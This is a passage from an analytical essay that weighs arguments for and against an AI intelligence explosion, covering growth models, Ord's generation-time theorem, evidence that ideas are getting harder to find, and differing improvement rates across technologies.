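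He bases this assumption on Moore's law. If constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, going from 200 units to 400 takes as long as going from 100 to 200. The same effort adds twice as many units the second time, so the effort per unit halves. If that trend continues after the system starts helping with the design, and its contribution grows as it improves, an explosion follows.

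Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because the semiconductor industry greatly increased its research to keep Moore's law going. He adds that a computer with a thousand times as many transistors is not a thousand times as intelligent. Once both errors are corrected, he argues, the history of chips suggests that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's formula would not produce even exponential growth.

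Bostrom also lists specific ways in which progress could become easy. A simulated brain would probably have obvious inefficiencies that engineers could remove, an AI could read the entire Library of Congress, and people could run the AI on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. For example, training on more text has greatly improved AI systems, but the supply of existing human writing is limited. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that general reasoning ability might become the main driver of a system's progress. Thorstad considers these suggestions restatements of the hypothesis rather than evidence for it, which seems fair, although neither is impossible.

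### How strong the feedback has to be

Recent models put the same question into one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the AI's capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves, *k* is a constant, and *r* measures how strongly capability feeds back on itself. Growth is exponential if *r* is 1 and slower if *r* is below 1. If *r* is above 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Bostrom's assumption about recalcitrance corresponds to an *r* of 2.

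To work out a value for *r*, researchers have borrowed a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

In this equation *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* (delta) is how productive each of them is. The exponent *λ* (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work and having to coordinate, which means that twice as many produce less than twice as much. With a *λ* of 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by 74 percent. The exponent *β* (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Each time technology doubles, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve falls by 29 percent if *β* is 0.5, and by half if *β* is 1.

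With a fixed number of human researchers, this model cannot produce even exponential growth. But AI could change the number of researchers. Ord describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026) in which AI can do research as well as people can, and *A* is the efficiency with which AI software uses computing power. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The number of researchers *L* is therefore the amount of computing power *C* multiplied by *A*. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives another factor of *A*^*λ*, and if computing power stays fixed, the exponents add up to

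*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

Growth is therefore singular if *λ* is greater than *β*, meaning that the extra AI researchers add more to progress than the growing difficulty of the work takes away. If *λ* is 0.8, growth is singular when *β* is 0.5 (*r* = 1.3) but slower than exponential when *β* is 1.0 (*r* = 0.8). The table shows both cases and the borderline case, with *A* starting at 1 and *k* equal to 1 per year.

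| Year | *β* = 1.0 (*r* = 0.8) | *β* = 0.8 (*r* = 1) | *β* = 0.5 (*r* = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 2,154 |
| 3.3 | 12.6 | 27 | 4.6 million |
| 3⅓ | 12.9 | 28 | no finite value |
| 10 | 243 | 22,026 | none |

The three curves are still fairly close after a year but diverge widely soon afterwards. Even the slowest reaches 243 times the starting level within ten years, so an *r* below 1 rules out a singularity but still allows very rapid progress.

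Davidson and colleagues find that automated research can produce singular growth even in a model that Jones built around diminishing returns, but only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Ord points out that this is, strictly speaking, an explosion of efficiency, or of AI labour, rather than of intelligence. He regards it as a kind of lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent as well as cheaper to run.

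Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) had already asked which side of the threshold real AI research is on, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*. They consider only software improvements, and their test is whether returns to software research are greater than one, meaning roughly that software efficiency more than doubles each time total research to date doubles. They conclude that automated research may well outpace diminishing returns, which would make progress accelerate even without better chips. They also consider two bottlenecks: finding better algorithms might require fast-growing computing power for experiments, and training each new system might take too long.

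Crowding might also work differently for machines. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with *n* times a scientist's capacity would be *more* than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share ideas completely, whereas people have to explain theirs in words. This would mean a *λ* above 1. Jones's model assumes that *λ* is at most 1, which makes sense for human scientists, but there is much less evidence that this holds for copies of the same AI.

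### Why each round must get shorter

All these equations assume that improvement is continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next, but real AI systems improve in steps. A laboratory trains a model, and that model helps to build a successor, which can't contribute until it is built. Ord calls the time taken by one round of this loop the *generation time*. He compares the loop to the feedback that makes a microphone howl near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to matter much, but a step in AI development could take months or years.

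If *A* starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of *A*² per year, it goes to infinity after exactly one year. If the improvement instead comes in yearly steps, each adding *A*² to *A*, then *A* is only 2 after one year, and 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the following years. This growth is still super-exponential, but *A* is finite in every year because a finite number of finite steps can't reach infinity.

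Only infinitely many steps in a finite time can do that, so the generation time has to approach zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. In Solomonoff's example, the generation time halves at each step, and the total is four years. If the generations instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year, and so on, the generation time still approaches zero, but the total is infinite. About 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years and about 270 million into the first twenty, but the number is finite at every date.

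Ord combines this with a condition on the gains. Write *T*ₙ for the length of the *n*th generation and Δ*A*ₙ for the increase in *A* that it brings. His theorem is that *A* has a singularity if and only if both of these are true:

- *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … has a finite sum, which he calls the Zeno condition.
- Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … grows without limit, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

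This follows from three cases. If the generations take infinite time in total, only finitely many can finish by any given date, so *A* is still finite on that date. If their gains have a finite total, *A* never exceeds that total. But if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and their total gain has no limit, *A* passes every finite level before that time is up.

Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, *A* grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity because the generations take infinitely long in total. If the *n*th generation instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*, there is a singularity. The gains shrink, but their total grows without limit, and all the generations fit into about 100 years.

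The slope of a curve is its rise divided by its run, so when machines improve in steps, the slope can become infinite within a finite time only if the time each generation takes shrinks to zero. The usual picture of an intelligence explosion misses this because it focuses on how much smarter each machine makes the next. The doubling time often quoted for AI progress does not show whether the generation time is shrinking to zero. If each generation takes a year but successive generations multiply *A* by 2, then by 4, then by 16, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at one year.

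Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing better training for a model takes months. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But this changes only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out quickly if the underlying model stayed the same.

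If the generation time has a minimum, there can be no singularity, but growth can still be super-exponential so long as the percentage gain per generation keeps rising. In the continuous equations, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite is unusual and needs a very particular formula, such as Kurzweil's double exponential. When Ord models the generations as separate steps, it becomes the usual kind of super-exponential growth.

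The theorem is about mathematical models, and no real process would reach infinity anyway, but it is useful in practice because it shows what to look for. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, capability would be about 310 times higher after a year but would always remain finite. Someone using the standard equation might wrongly conclude from the same figures that a singularity was coming. Ord does not find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

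### The phases of an explosion

Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion might unfold if each generation improves AI by the same percentage. At first, people do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time, so the annual percentage growth rate rises. Growth is then super-exponential, and the hyperbolic models may fit it well.

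Then the generation time approaches its minimum, which ends the acceleration. Research is now fully automatic, and growth settles into a new exponential, much steeper than the original one. Finally, AI approaches some ceiling on its capability, which ends the growth, and the exponential turns out to have been the early part of an S-curve.

The example with the half-year minimum follows the middle of this course, with doublings that speed up for three and a half years and then continue at two per year. Whether such a process would cause a discontinuity in human history depends on the length of the shortest generation and the number of generations before the ceiling. If each generation doubles capability, a half-year minimum allows capability to grow fourfold every year, while a one-month minimum allows it to grow more than 4,000-fold.

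Ord's sketch is only one possibility. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth would become linear once the generation time stopped falling. If the gains per generation grew fast enough, growth would stay super-exponential until the ceiling. The process might also stall earlier because of some limitation in the AI that started it.

### Singularities that depend on the measure

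None of these models specifies what *A* is. If it is meant to be intelligence, someone has to rank AI systems by intelligence and then decide how much more intelligent one is than another. The second task is hard even in chess, where the first is easy. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so measured by the odds themselves, the same programs have improved exponentially.

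Chalmers recognizes that his argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If the proportionality thesis holds for one measure, it almost certainly fails for another, perhaps the logarithm of the first. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that match our intuitions about intelligence reasonably well.

A singularity is harder to remove than an exponential because it remains after a switch to a logarithmic scale. Ord calls two measures *similar* if each grows without limit whenever the other does. People who use similar measures will agree on whether growth is singular, even if they disagree about whether it is exponential.

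When two measures of progress are not similar, one can have a singularity where the other has none. Suppose engineers make a machine more and more reliable until, on a certain date, it stops making mistakes. The percentage of tasks it gets right rises to 100 and stays there, while the average time between its failures rises from hours to years and becomes infinite on that date. Both measures are sensible, and nothing impossible has happened. Physicists had a similar problem with black holes. The equations that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 have a singularity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it was only a result of the coordinates he had used. The singularity at the centre remains in all coordinates.

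This matters for the time horizon, one of the most popular measures of AI progress, which is used by the evaluation organization METR. It is the length of task an AI can complete with a certain reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. In recent years it has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would show only that AI could do the kinds of computer work in the test without failing, however long the job was. The AI might still be less creative than people or much slower to learn from new experience.

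The measure that gives *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β* has the same weakness. Software could in principle become efficient enough to provide almost unlimited AI labour while the AI remained poor at work that nobody knows how to score. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks performance may level off where no such check exists. This is a more concrete form of Chalmers's worry that the ability that grows explosively may not be correlated with the abilities people care about.

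Even with a good measure, nobody could confirm or rule out a coming singularity using data from a limited period, because the conditions in Ord's theorem concern the whole future of the process. Slow growth now could give way to fast growth later, or the reverse. An estimate of *r* above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but if the true value is close to 1, ordinary measurement error could put the estimate on the wrong side. The generation time is easier to observe, since AI companies know how long they take to train each model. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report it.

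## The case that each advance is harder than the last

Machines that design machines would not cause an intelligence explosion if the work got harder too quickly, and sceptics think it would. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence could keep growing as fast as the singularity hypothesis requires while it rose by many orders of magnitude. He does not call such growth physically impossible, and he is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence.

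His first reason is that the hypothesis needs very good evidence, because a claim that machines will surpass people in intelligence as far as people surpass mice starts with a low probability. Thorstad does not find that evidence in Chalmers's example of Turing or in Bostrom's reading of Moore's law, and he concludes that nobody should yet put much confidence in the hypothesis.

Readers challenged Thorstad in the comments on *Summary*, an online digest of the paper. One said that world economic growth had been hyperbolic over the long run, so more of the same would hardly be extraordinary. That pattern broke down in the 1960s, however, so advocates can't assume that it will resume. Another reader asked why the growth had to be sustained, when a few days of explosive growth might be enough. Thorstad replied that a short acceleration ends up like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which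 was impressive but hardly a discontinuity. But the number of doublings matters here, not the number of years, because ten doublings produce a thousandfold gain whether they take ten weeks or ten centuries.

### Fishing from a pond

The second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easy fish near the surface go first, and the rest are deeper and warier, so the wait for each catch grows from minutes to days. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

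AI researchers have already made some of the easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of gains that can be made only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

Machines might be better than people at finding new ideas. One reason human research slows down is that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, and Thorstad accepts that AI would cope with this much better. But he argues that the main problem is that the easiest ideas are found first, which leaves harder ones for any researcher, human or machine. Even a small loss of productivity in each round of self-improvement would compound into a very large one over many rounds.

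### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Research productivity stays level if a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing by a fixed percentage each year.

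Research productivity fell in almost every area Bloom and colleagues studied. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Corn yields roughly doubled between 1969 and 2009, while research into better seed grew more than twentyfold. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of published clinical trials. This ratio rose until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985 to about one in 2006. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

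A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, described on the blog Nintil, applied the same method to firms in Germany and China and found a decline there too.

### The dispute over the cause

Few economists dispute that research spending has grown much faster than its results, but several deny that scarcer ideas are the reason. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom's method compares each year's growth with the number of researchers in that year, even though agricultural research can take many years to pay off and its results gradually lose their value. This is a fair criticism of the individual figures, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the trend. If research effort grows at a steady rate, using the number of researchers from ten years earlier changes every figure by the same proportion and doesn't affect the rate of decline.

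The OECD attributes the dispute to how progress is measured, because Bloom's method tests whether steady research effort produces steady percentage growth. An alternative is to test whether it produces a steady absolute gain, such as the same number of extra bushels per acre each year. That may be a fairer test of whether ideas are getting harder to find, but passing it would not support the singularity hypothesis much. If a fixed number of researchers adds a fixed amount each year, *β* is 1 in Jones's equation, and automated research then produces singular growth only if *λ* is above 1.

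In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked patents to census records for all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021, to study the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose over the period. When a firm raised its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent at the start of the period and 4.8 percent near the end. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this link did not weaken. Fort and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas has held growth back. They caution that patents cover only some ideas, and the others may have become scarcer.

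The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In Jones's equation, leaving crowding aside, the number of new ideas per researcher rises as long as *β* is below 1, but the *percentage* growth per researcher falls whenever *β* is above 0. A *β* of 0.5 would therefore both raise patents per dollar and lower research productivity as Bloom measures it.

Two other explanations matter for AI because they might not apply to machines. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The rising returns to R&D*, found that US manufacturers' research became more effective between 1976 and 2018, but also made rivals' innovations obsolete sooner. This hurts the firms that fall behind, but the technology still advances. Fort and colleagues also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that average productivity falls for a while when research expands and draws in people less suited to it. A company could avoid this by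 running a thousand more copies of its best AI researcher.

The chip figures are the hardest to dismiss because they are based on transistor counts rather than economic output. Chips are also the closest of Bloom's cases to AI.

### When more researchers are enough

Research productivity can fall throughout an intelligence explosion, as long as the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work. The Moore's law figures show roughly how demanding that condition is.

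From 1971 to 2014, chips went through about 21 doublings while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. In Ord's example of AI researchers that keep doubling the speed of their own computers, infinitely many doublings fit into four years if the work never gets harder. If each doubling takes 14 percent more research than the last, the doublings take two years, then 1.14, 0.65, 0.37 and so on, for a total of about 4.7 years. Diminishing returns as strong as those in chip research would delay the singularity in this example by eight months.

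The table shows how the result changes with the difficulty. In every row, the first doubling takes two years, and each doubling doubles the research done per year.

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Second doubling (years) | Fifth doubling (years) | All five (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 times (chips) | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| 2 times | 2 | 2 | 10 |
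| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| 20 times (roughly corn) | 20 | 20,000 | 22,222 |

In the second row, each researcher achieves a third less with every doubling, yet progress speeds up. The break-even point is a doubling of difficulty. Beyond it, Thorstad is right that the losses compound, and if AI were like corn, self-improvement would be over almost as soon as it began. (A minimum generation time would prevent infinitely many doublings in the first two rows, though not the acceleration.)

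So the sceptics need returns to diminish quickly enough to prevent runaway acceleration, and in Moore's law, Thorstad's main example from computing, they diminish too slowly. Thorstad replies that doubling the number of transistors does not double the useful research a machine can do. The 14 percent would then be the increase in difficulty for much less than a doubling of research capacity.

Nobody knows which row AI software belongs in. Software may be easier to improve than chips because a new algorithm doesn't need a new factory. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists reasons why existing estimates could be wrong in either direction. Most estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of AI systems available to do research depends on how efficiently the model runs. Developers also had more computing power every year,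 and some of the progress attributed to better software may have depended on it. If so, software research would slow down without new chips. But the estimates also treat researchers as interchangeable, and even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. In that case, AI that became smarter as well as more efficient would contribute more to research than the estimates imply.

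According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), acceleration would sustain itself if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made research at Anthropic, the AI company behind both models, at least 15 percent more productive. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the ECI, an index that combines many AI benchmarks. A rough calculation from the past two years suggests that the real gain is smaller, but the paper warns that there is almost no direct evidence on this. The estimate favours the sceptics, at least for AI that still does only part of the research.

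### Bottlenecks and test scores

The third reason is that the slowest part of a process can limit the whole. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times as fast, however much the other steps improve. Thorstad thinks at least some steps in self-improvement would probably be like this. But a tenfold speed-up would still be enough for Ord's decade of progress every year.

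In AI research, the obvious candidate for a bottleneck is the computing power needed for experiments. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion from software alone looks possible if more thinking can easily make up for fewer experiments. If it can't, a fixed stock of chips limits the total research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each idea to make the next so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one without any AI, which the paper describes as fairly implausible.

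A bottleneck can also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a model in which some research tasks still need people, but the share of such tasks falls as AI improves. Research capacity increases as effective computing power grows and as the human share shrinks, and in the long run the slower of these two processes determines the pace. An explosion is possible in this model if neither lags too far behind.

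Thorstad's fourth reason, that growth eventually meets physical limits, matters only if AI is near those limits. His fifth is that performance improves much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

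Progress in chess and Go looks linear partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Thorstad invited advocates to find a plausible measure that grows exponentially and wrote that nobody had. METR's time horizon is now one candidate, though it covers only computer tasks. Models like Solomonoff's also avoid much of the problem, because they depend on having more AI researchers rather than smarter ones.

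### The complexity brake

Research might also slow down because its subject proves more complicated than expected. *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves, calls this the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge to describe it, and their theories get more complicated. Allen and Greaves's main example is the brain. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observe that the closer researchers look at it, the more variation they find between neurons.

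AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets the argument out as a series of premises. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware. To get that software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy one, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045, Kurzweil's date, would require neuroscience to speed up massively, but the complexity brake slows it down.

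Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, answered within days that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. AI developers later made progress without brain scans or a detailed theory of the brain, by training large neural networks on data. They only partly understood the networks themselves. The AI that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was built this way.

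Later work has therefore made outdated the premise that AI would advance only as fast as brain science. The brain may still be as complicated as Allen and Greaves thought, and their complexity brake could still slow any research that depends on understanding a complicated system, such as a search for new drugs. It could also slow AI research if trial and error stopped working and developers had to understand their models before they could improve them.

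### Gains that halve

Walsh expects superhuman AI within thirty or forty years but doubts that progress will become runaway. One of his reasons is that AI systems have tended to improve quickly at first and then get stuck. A machine could improve itself forever and still not get very far. If its ability starts at 1 and grows by ½, then ¼, then ⅛, with each gain half the last, it never reaches 2.

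The arithmetic is right, but Walsh assumed the halving for illustration and did not measure it. Gains of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink forever, but their total has no limit, as in one of Ord's examples. This helps advocates only slightly, since the machine would need more than 12,000 generations to reach 10. Shrinking gains do not prove that there is a ceiling, but they can slow progress enough to prevent a runaway without one.

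In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam derives a similar ceiling by supposing that the work needed to design a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design one 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That second AI could design one 19 percent more intelligent again, and all the gains together would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

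These figures follow if every generation works for the same length of time and starts from nothing. Suppose it takes 4 units of work to build the first AI, whose intelligence is 2. In the same time this AI does 8 units, enough to build one with an intelligence of √8, or 2.83. That one does 11.3 units, which gives 3.36, and the series approaches 4. But engineers usually keep some of their predecessors' work. If the first AI adds its 8 units to the 4 already done, its successor has an intelligence of √12, or 3.46, and the next two reach about 5.1 and 6.8. Under the same law of difficulty, intelligence now grows in nearly a straight line with no ceiling. This is not an explosion either, at least if each generation is a single machine.

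Recent gains in METR's time horizon have been getting larger in absolute terms, whereas in a halving series each gain would be half the last. But AI companies achieved this with rapidly growing spending on computing, so it is weak evidence about what a machine could do for itself with a fixed budget.

### Being good at a task and getting better at it

Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments against a singularity is that its advocates confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. He asks why Chalmers expected people to improve the learning algorithm soon after machine learning produced a human-level AI. Learning algorithms often reach a plateau on a particular task, and no amount of adjustment gets them past it. When he wrote, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, mostly through more data and bigger networks, but better speech recognition had done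 nothing to improve deep learning. People had made every improvement to the learning algorithms. He sees the same pattern in humans, who find it much easier to improve at a given task than at learning in general.

The comparison with people is not very close, because engineers can change any part of an AI and test the result, while nobody can edit their own brain. The speech example is also out of date. A speech recognizer could not improve deep learning because it could not write programs or run experiments, which make up much of AI research. AI systems can now do both. Ord starts his analysis from the fact that developers increasingly use AI in AI research.

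Walsh's claim that only human intelligence improves the algorithms is therefore out of date, but his distinction still holds. An AI could get much better at tasks such as writing code and running experiments without getting better at choosing which experiments to run. If that choice limits progress, a company could have a hundred times as many AI researchers and find that most of them were testing the same few ideas.

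## The case that different technologies follow different curves

Research gets harder much faster in some fields than in others, as Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips and corn show, so there may be no growth curve that all technologies share. Critics who make this objection can accept that computing improves exponentially, and even that it will continue to do so for decades, but they deny that this is a reason to expect the same from medicine, aircraft or batteries.

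### Borrowing the curve of computer chips

Nordmann accuses singularity enthusiasts of taking the growth curve of one industry and applying it to nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain science. He argues that Moore's law described chips so well partly because chipmakers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it, and that even they expected to reach physical limits eventually. Assuming that the law will continue for chips is already an extrapolation, and applying it to another field adds a second one.

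His main example is the brain–computer interface, a device that lets a person control a computer with signals from the brain. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute this way, and by 2006 they could send 40 bits, or five letters. If this growth continued, the argument went, brain interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020.

Nordmann does not explain how anyone arrived at 2020, but the date fits his accusation fairly well. Five letters a minute is about one word. If that speed doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would reach 128 words a minute by 2020, close to the roughly 150 of ordinary conversation. The two measurements imply a doubling time of less than a year, which would have put the date at about 2013.

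Brain interfaces still don't match speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. He used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. In tests where he tried to say words shown on a screen, the system got more than 99 percent of them right. In daily use, he rated 53 percent of his sentences completely correct at the first attempt.

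Other systems have been faster but had drawbacks. One reached 78 words a minute but got a quarter of them wrong, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that another reached 91 words a minute when the user chose from 50 set phrases, but only 47.5 with a vocabulary of 1,024 words.

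An increase from one word a minute in 2006 to 56 in 2026 is growth of about 22 percent a year. (Words are a safer basis for this comparison than bits, because the standard formula for bits treats every word as equally likely, which *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) considers a poor fit for natural language.) That growth is fast, but it means doubling every three and a half years rather than every two. Doubling every two years would have produced a thousandfold gain over the two decades instead of a 56-fold one.

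So Nordmann was right to distrust the forecast, though he was less accurate about the obstacle. He thought the critical limit was how hard users had to concentrate, and that reducing this effort would require knowing far more about how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. The implant in Card's study avoids this problem by reading the brain's commands to the speech muscles. Its user found it less effortful to mouth words silently than to voice them, and he could go on for up to 19 hours a day. But a device that decodes attempted speech can't run faster than its user can attempt to speak.

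Nordmann's second example is the "lab on a chip", which makes many biochemical measurements from one drop of blood. Visionaries expected these chips to follow a second Moore's law and transform diagnosis. Nordmann argues that more measurements would not help much without great advances in physiology, pathology and systems biology, and that doctors already have more data than they can use.

### Information and energy

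In *Plateau of Progress*, a Technium blog post about a chart of vehicle speeds, the technology writer Kevin Kelly suggests a way to tell which technologies resemble chips. He observes that most technologies that have followed Kurzweil's curves handle information, while those that depend on energy, such as transport, solar power and batteries, generally double much more slowly.

In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the energy researcher Vaclav Smil calculated long-run rates of improvement for several of the slower fields. US corn yields have risen by 2 percent a year since 1950. The efficiency of steam turbines in power stations rose by about 1.5 percent a year over the twentieth century, and the efficiency of indoor lighting rose by 2.6 percent a year between 1881 and 2014. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by 1.7 percent a year from 1950 to 2010. Smil concludes that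 energy, materials and transport mostly improve by 1.5 to 3 percent a year, about a tenth of the rate for microchips.

A tenfold difference in annual growth rates produces an enormous difference in performance over a few decades. In 30 years, growth of 3 percent a year multiplies performance by 2.4, while growth of 40 percent a year multiplies it by about 24,000.

This also makes it hard to say what the growth of technology as a whole means. The table shows two imaginary technologies that both start at 1 and grow at constant percentage rates, along with their average.

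| Year | Slow technology (3% a year) | Fast technology (40% a year) | Average of the two | Growth of the average over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21.5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.34 | 29 | 15 | 38% |
| 30 | 2.4 | 24,201 | 12,102 | 40% |

Neither technology accelerates, but their average does, because the faster one makes up a growing share of it. Multiplying the two numbers and taking the square root instead gives a result that grows at a steady 20 percent a year. A product that needs both technologies in fixed proportions improves by 3 percent a year. The same two histories can therefore support three different accounts of how fast technology is improving, so anyone who reports that technology in general is accelerating has to explain how they combined its parts.

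### Fifty-three price records

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested whether technologies follow separate curves, using cost records for 66 technologies chosen mainly for the availability of data. They dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The costs of the remaining 53 tended to fall exponentially, but at very different rates. The table gives some of their estimates as yearly percentages.

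| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 4% | 17 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

Some of the excluded technologies have not become cheaper. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and US nuclear electricity has become two or three times as expensive since the first plants opened.

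These figures fit Kelly's distinction. The sample has four kinds of computing and optical hardware and four energy technologies with a significant trend. On the logarithmic scale that Farmer and Lafond use, even the slowest-improving hardware, the laser diode, improved more than three times as fast as the fastest-improving energy technology, solar modules. But the price of solar panels has also been falling exponentially, though more slowly than the price of transistors, so Kelly goes too far when he writes in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* that the decline has not been exponential.

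DNA sequencing looks like an exception, since it belongs to biology but has improved faster than computer chips. The biophysicist Rob Carlson told Kelly that Moore's law had little to do with this, and that most of the savings came from running reactions in parallel, new methods and cheaper reagents. So a field outside electronics can improve very quickly on a curve of its own. But a sequencer reads information, so Kelly's rule would predict its fast improvement, and medicine as a whole did not improve as quickly as sequencing did. The number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen for decades, which is close to what Nordmann said about the lab on a chip.

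Farmer and Lafond also checked how well such trends predict the future. They repeatedly put themselves at some past date, estimated the trend from the five latest yearly changes, and projected it up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. The errors grew with time for two reasons. Each year brings new surprises that add to the old ones, and a small mistake in the estimated slope matters more the further one extends the line. In their simplest model, the average squared error is proportional to

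*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

where *τ* (tau) is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes behind the forecast. With *m* at 5, this is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead, so the typical error is about nine times as large. (These are errors in the logarithm of the cost, so in dollars the range widens even more.) The technologies that improved fastest were also the hardest to predict.

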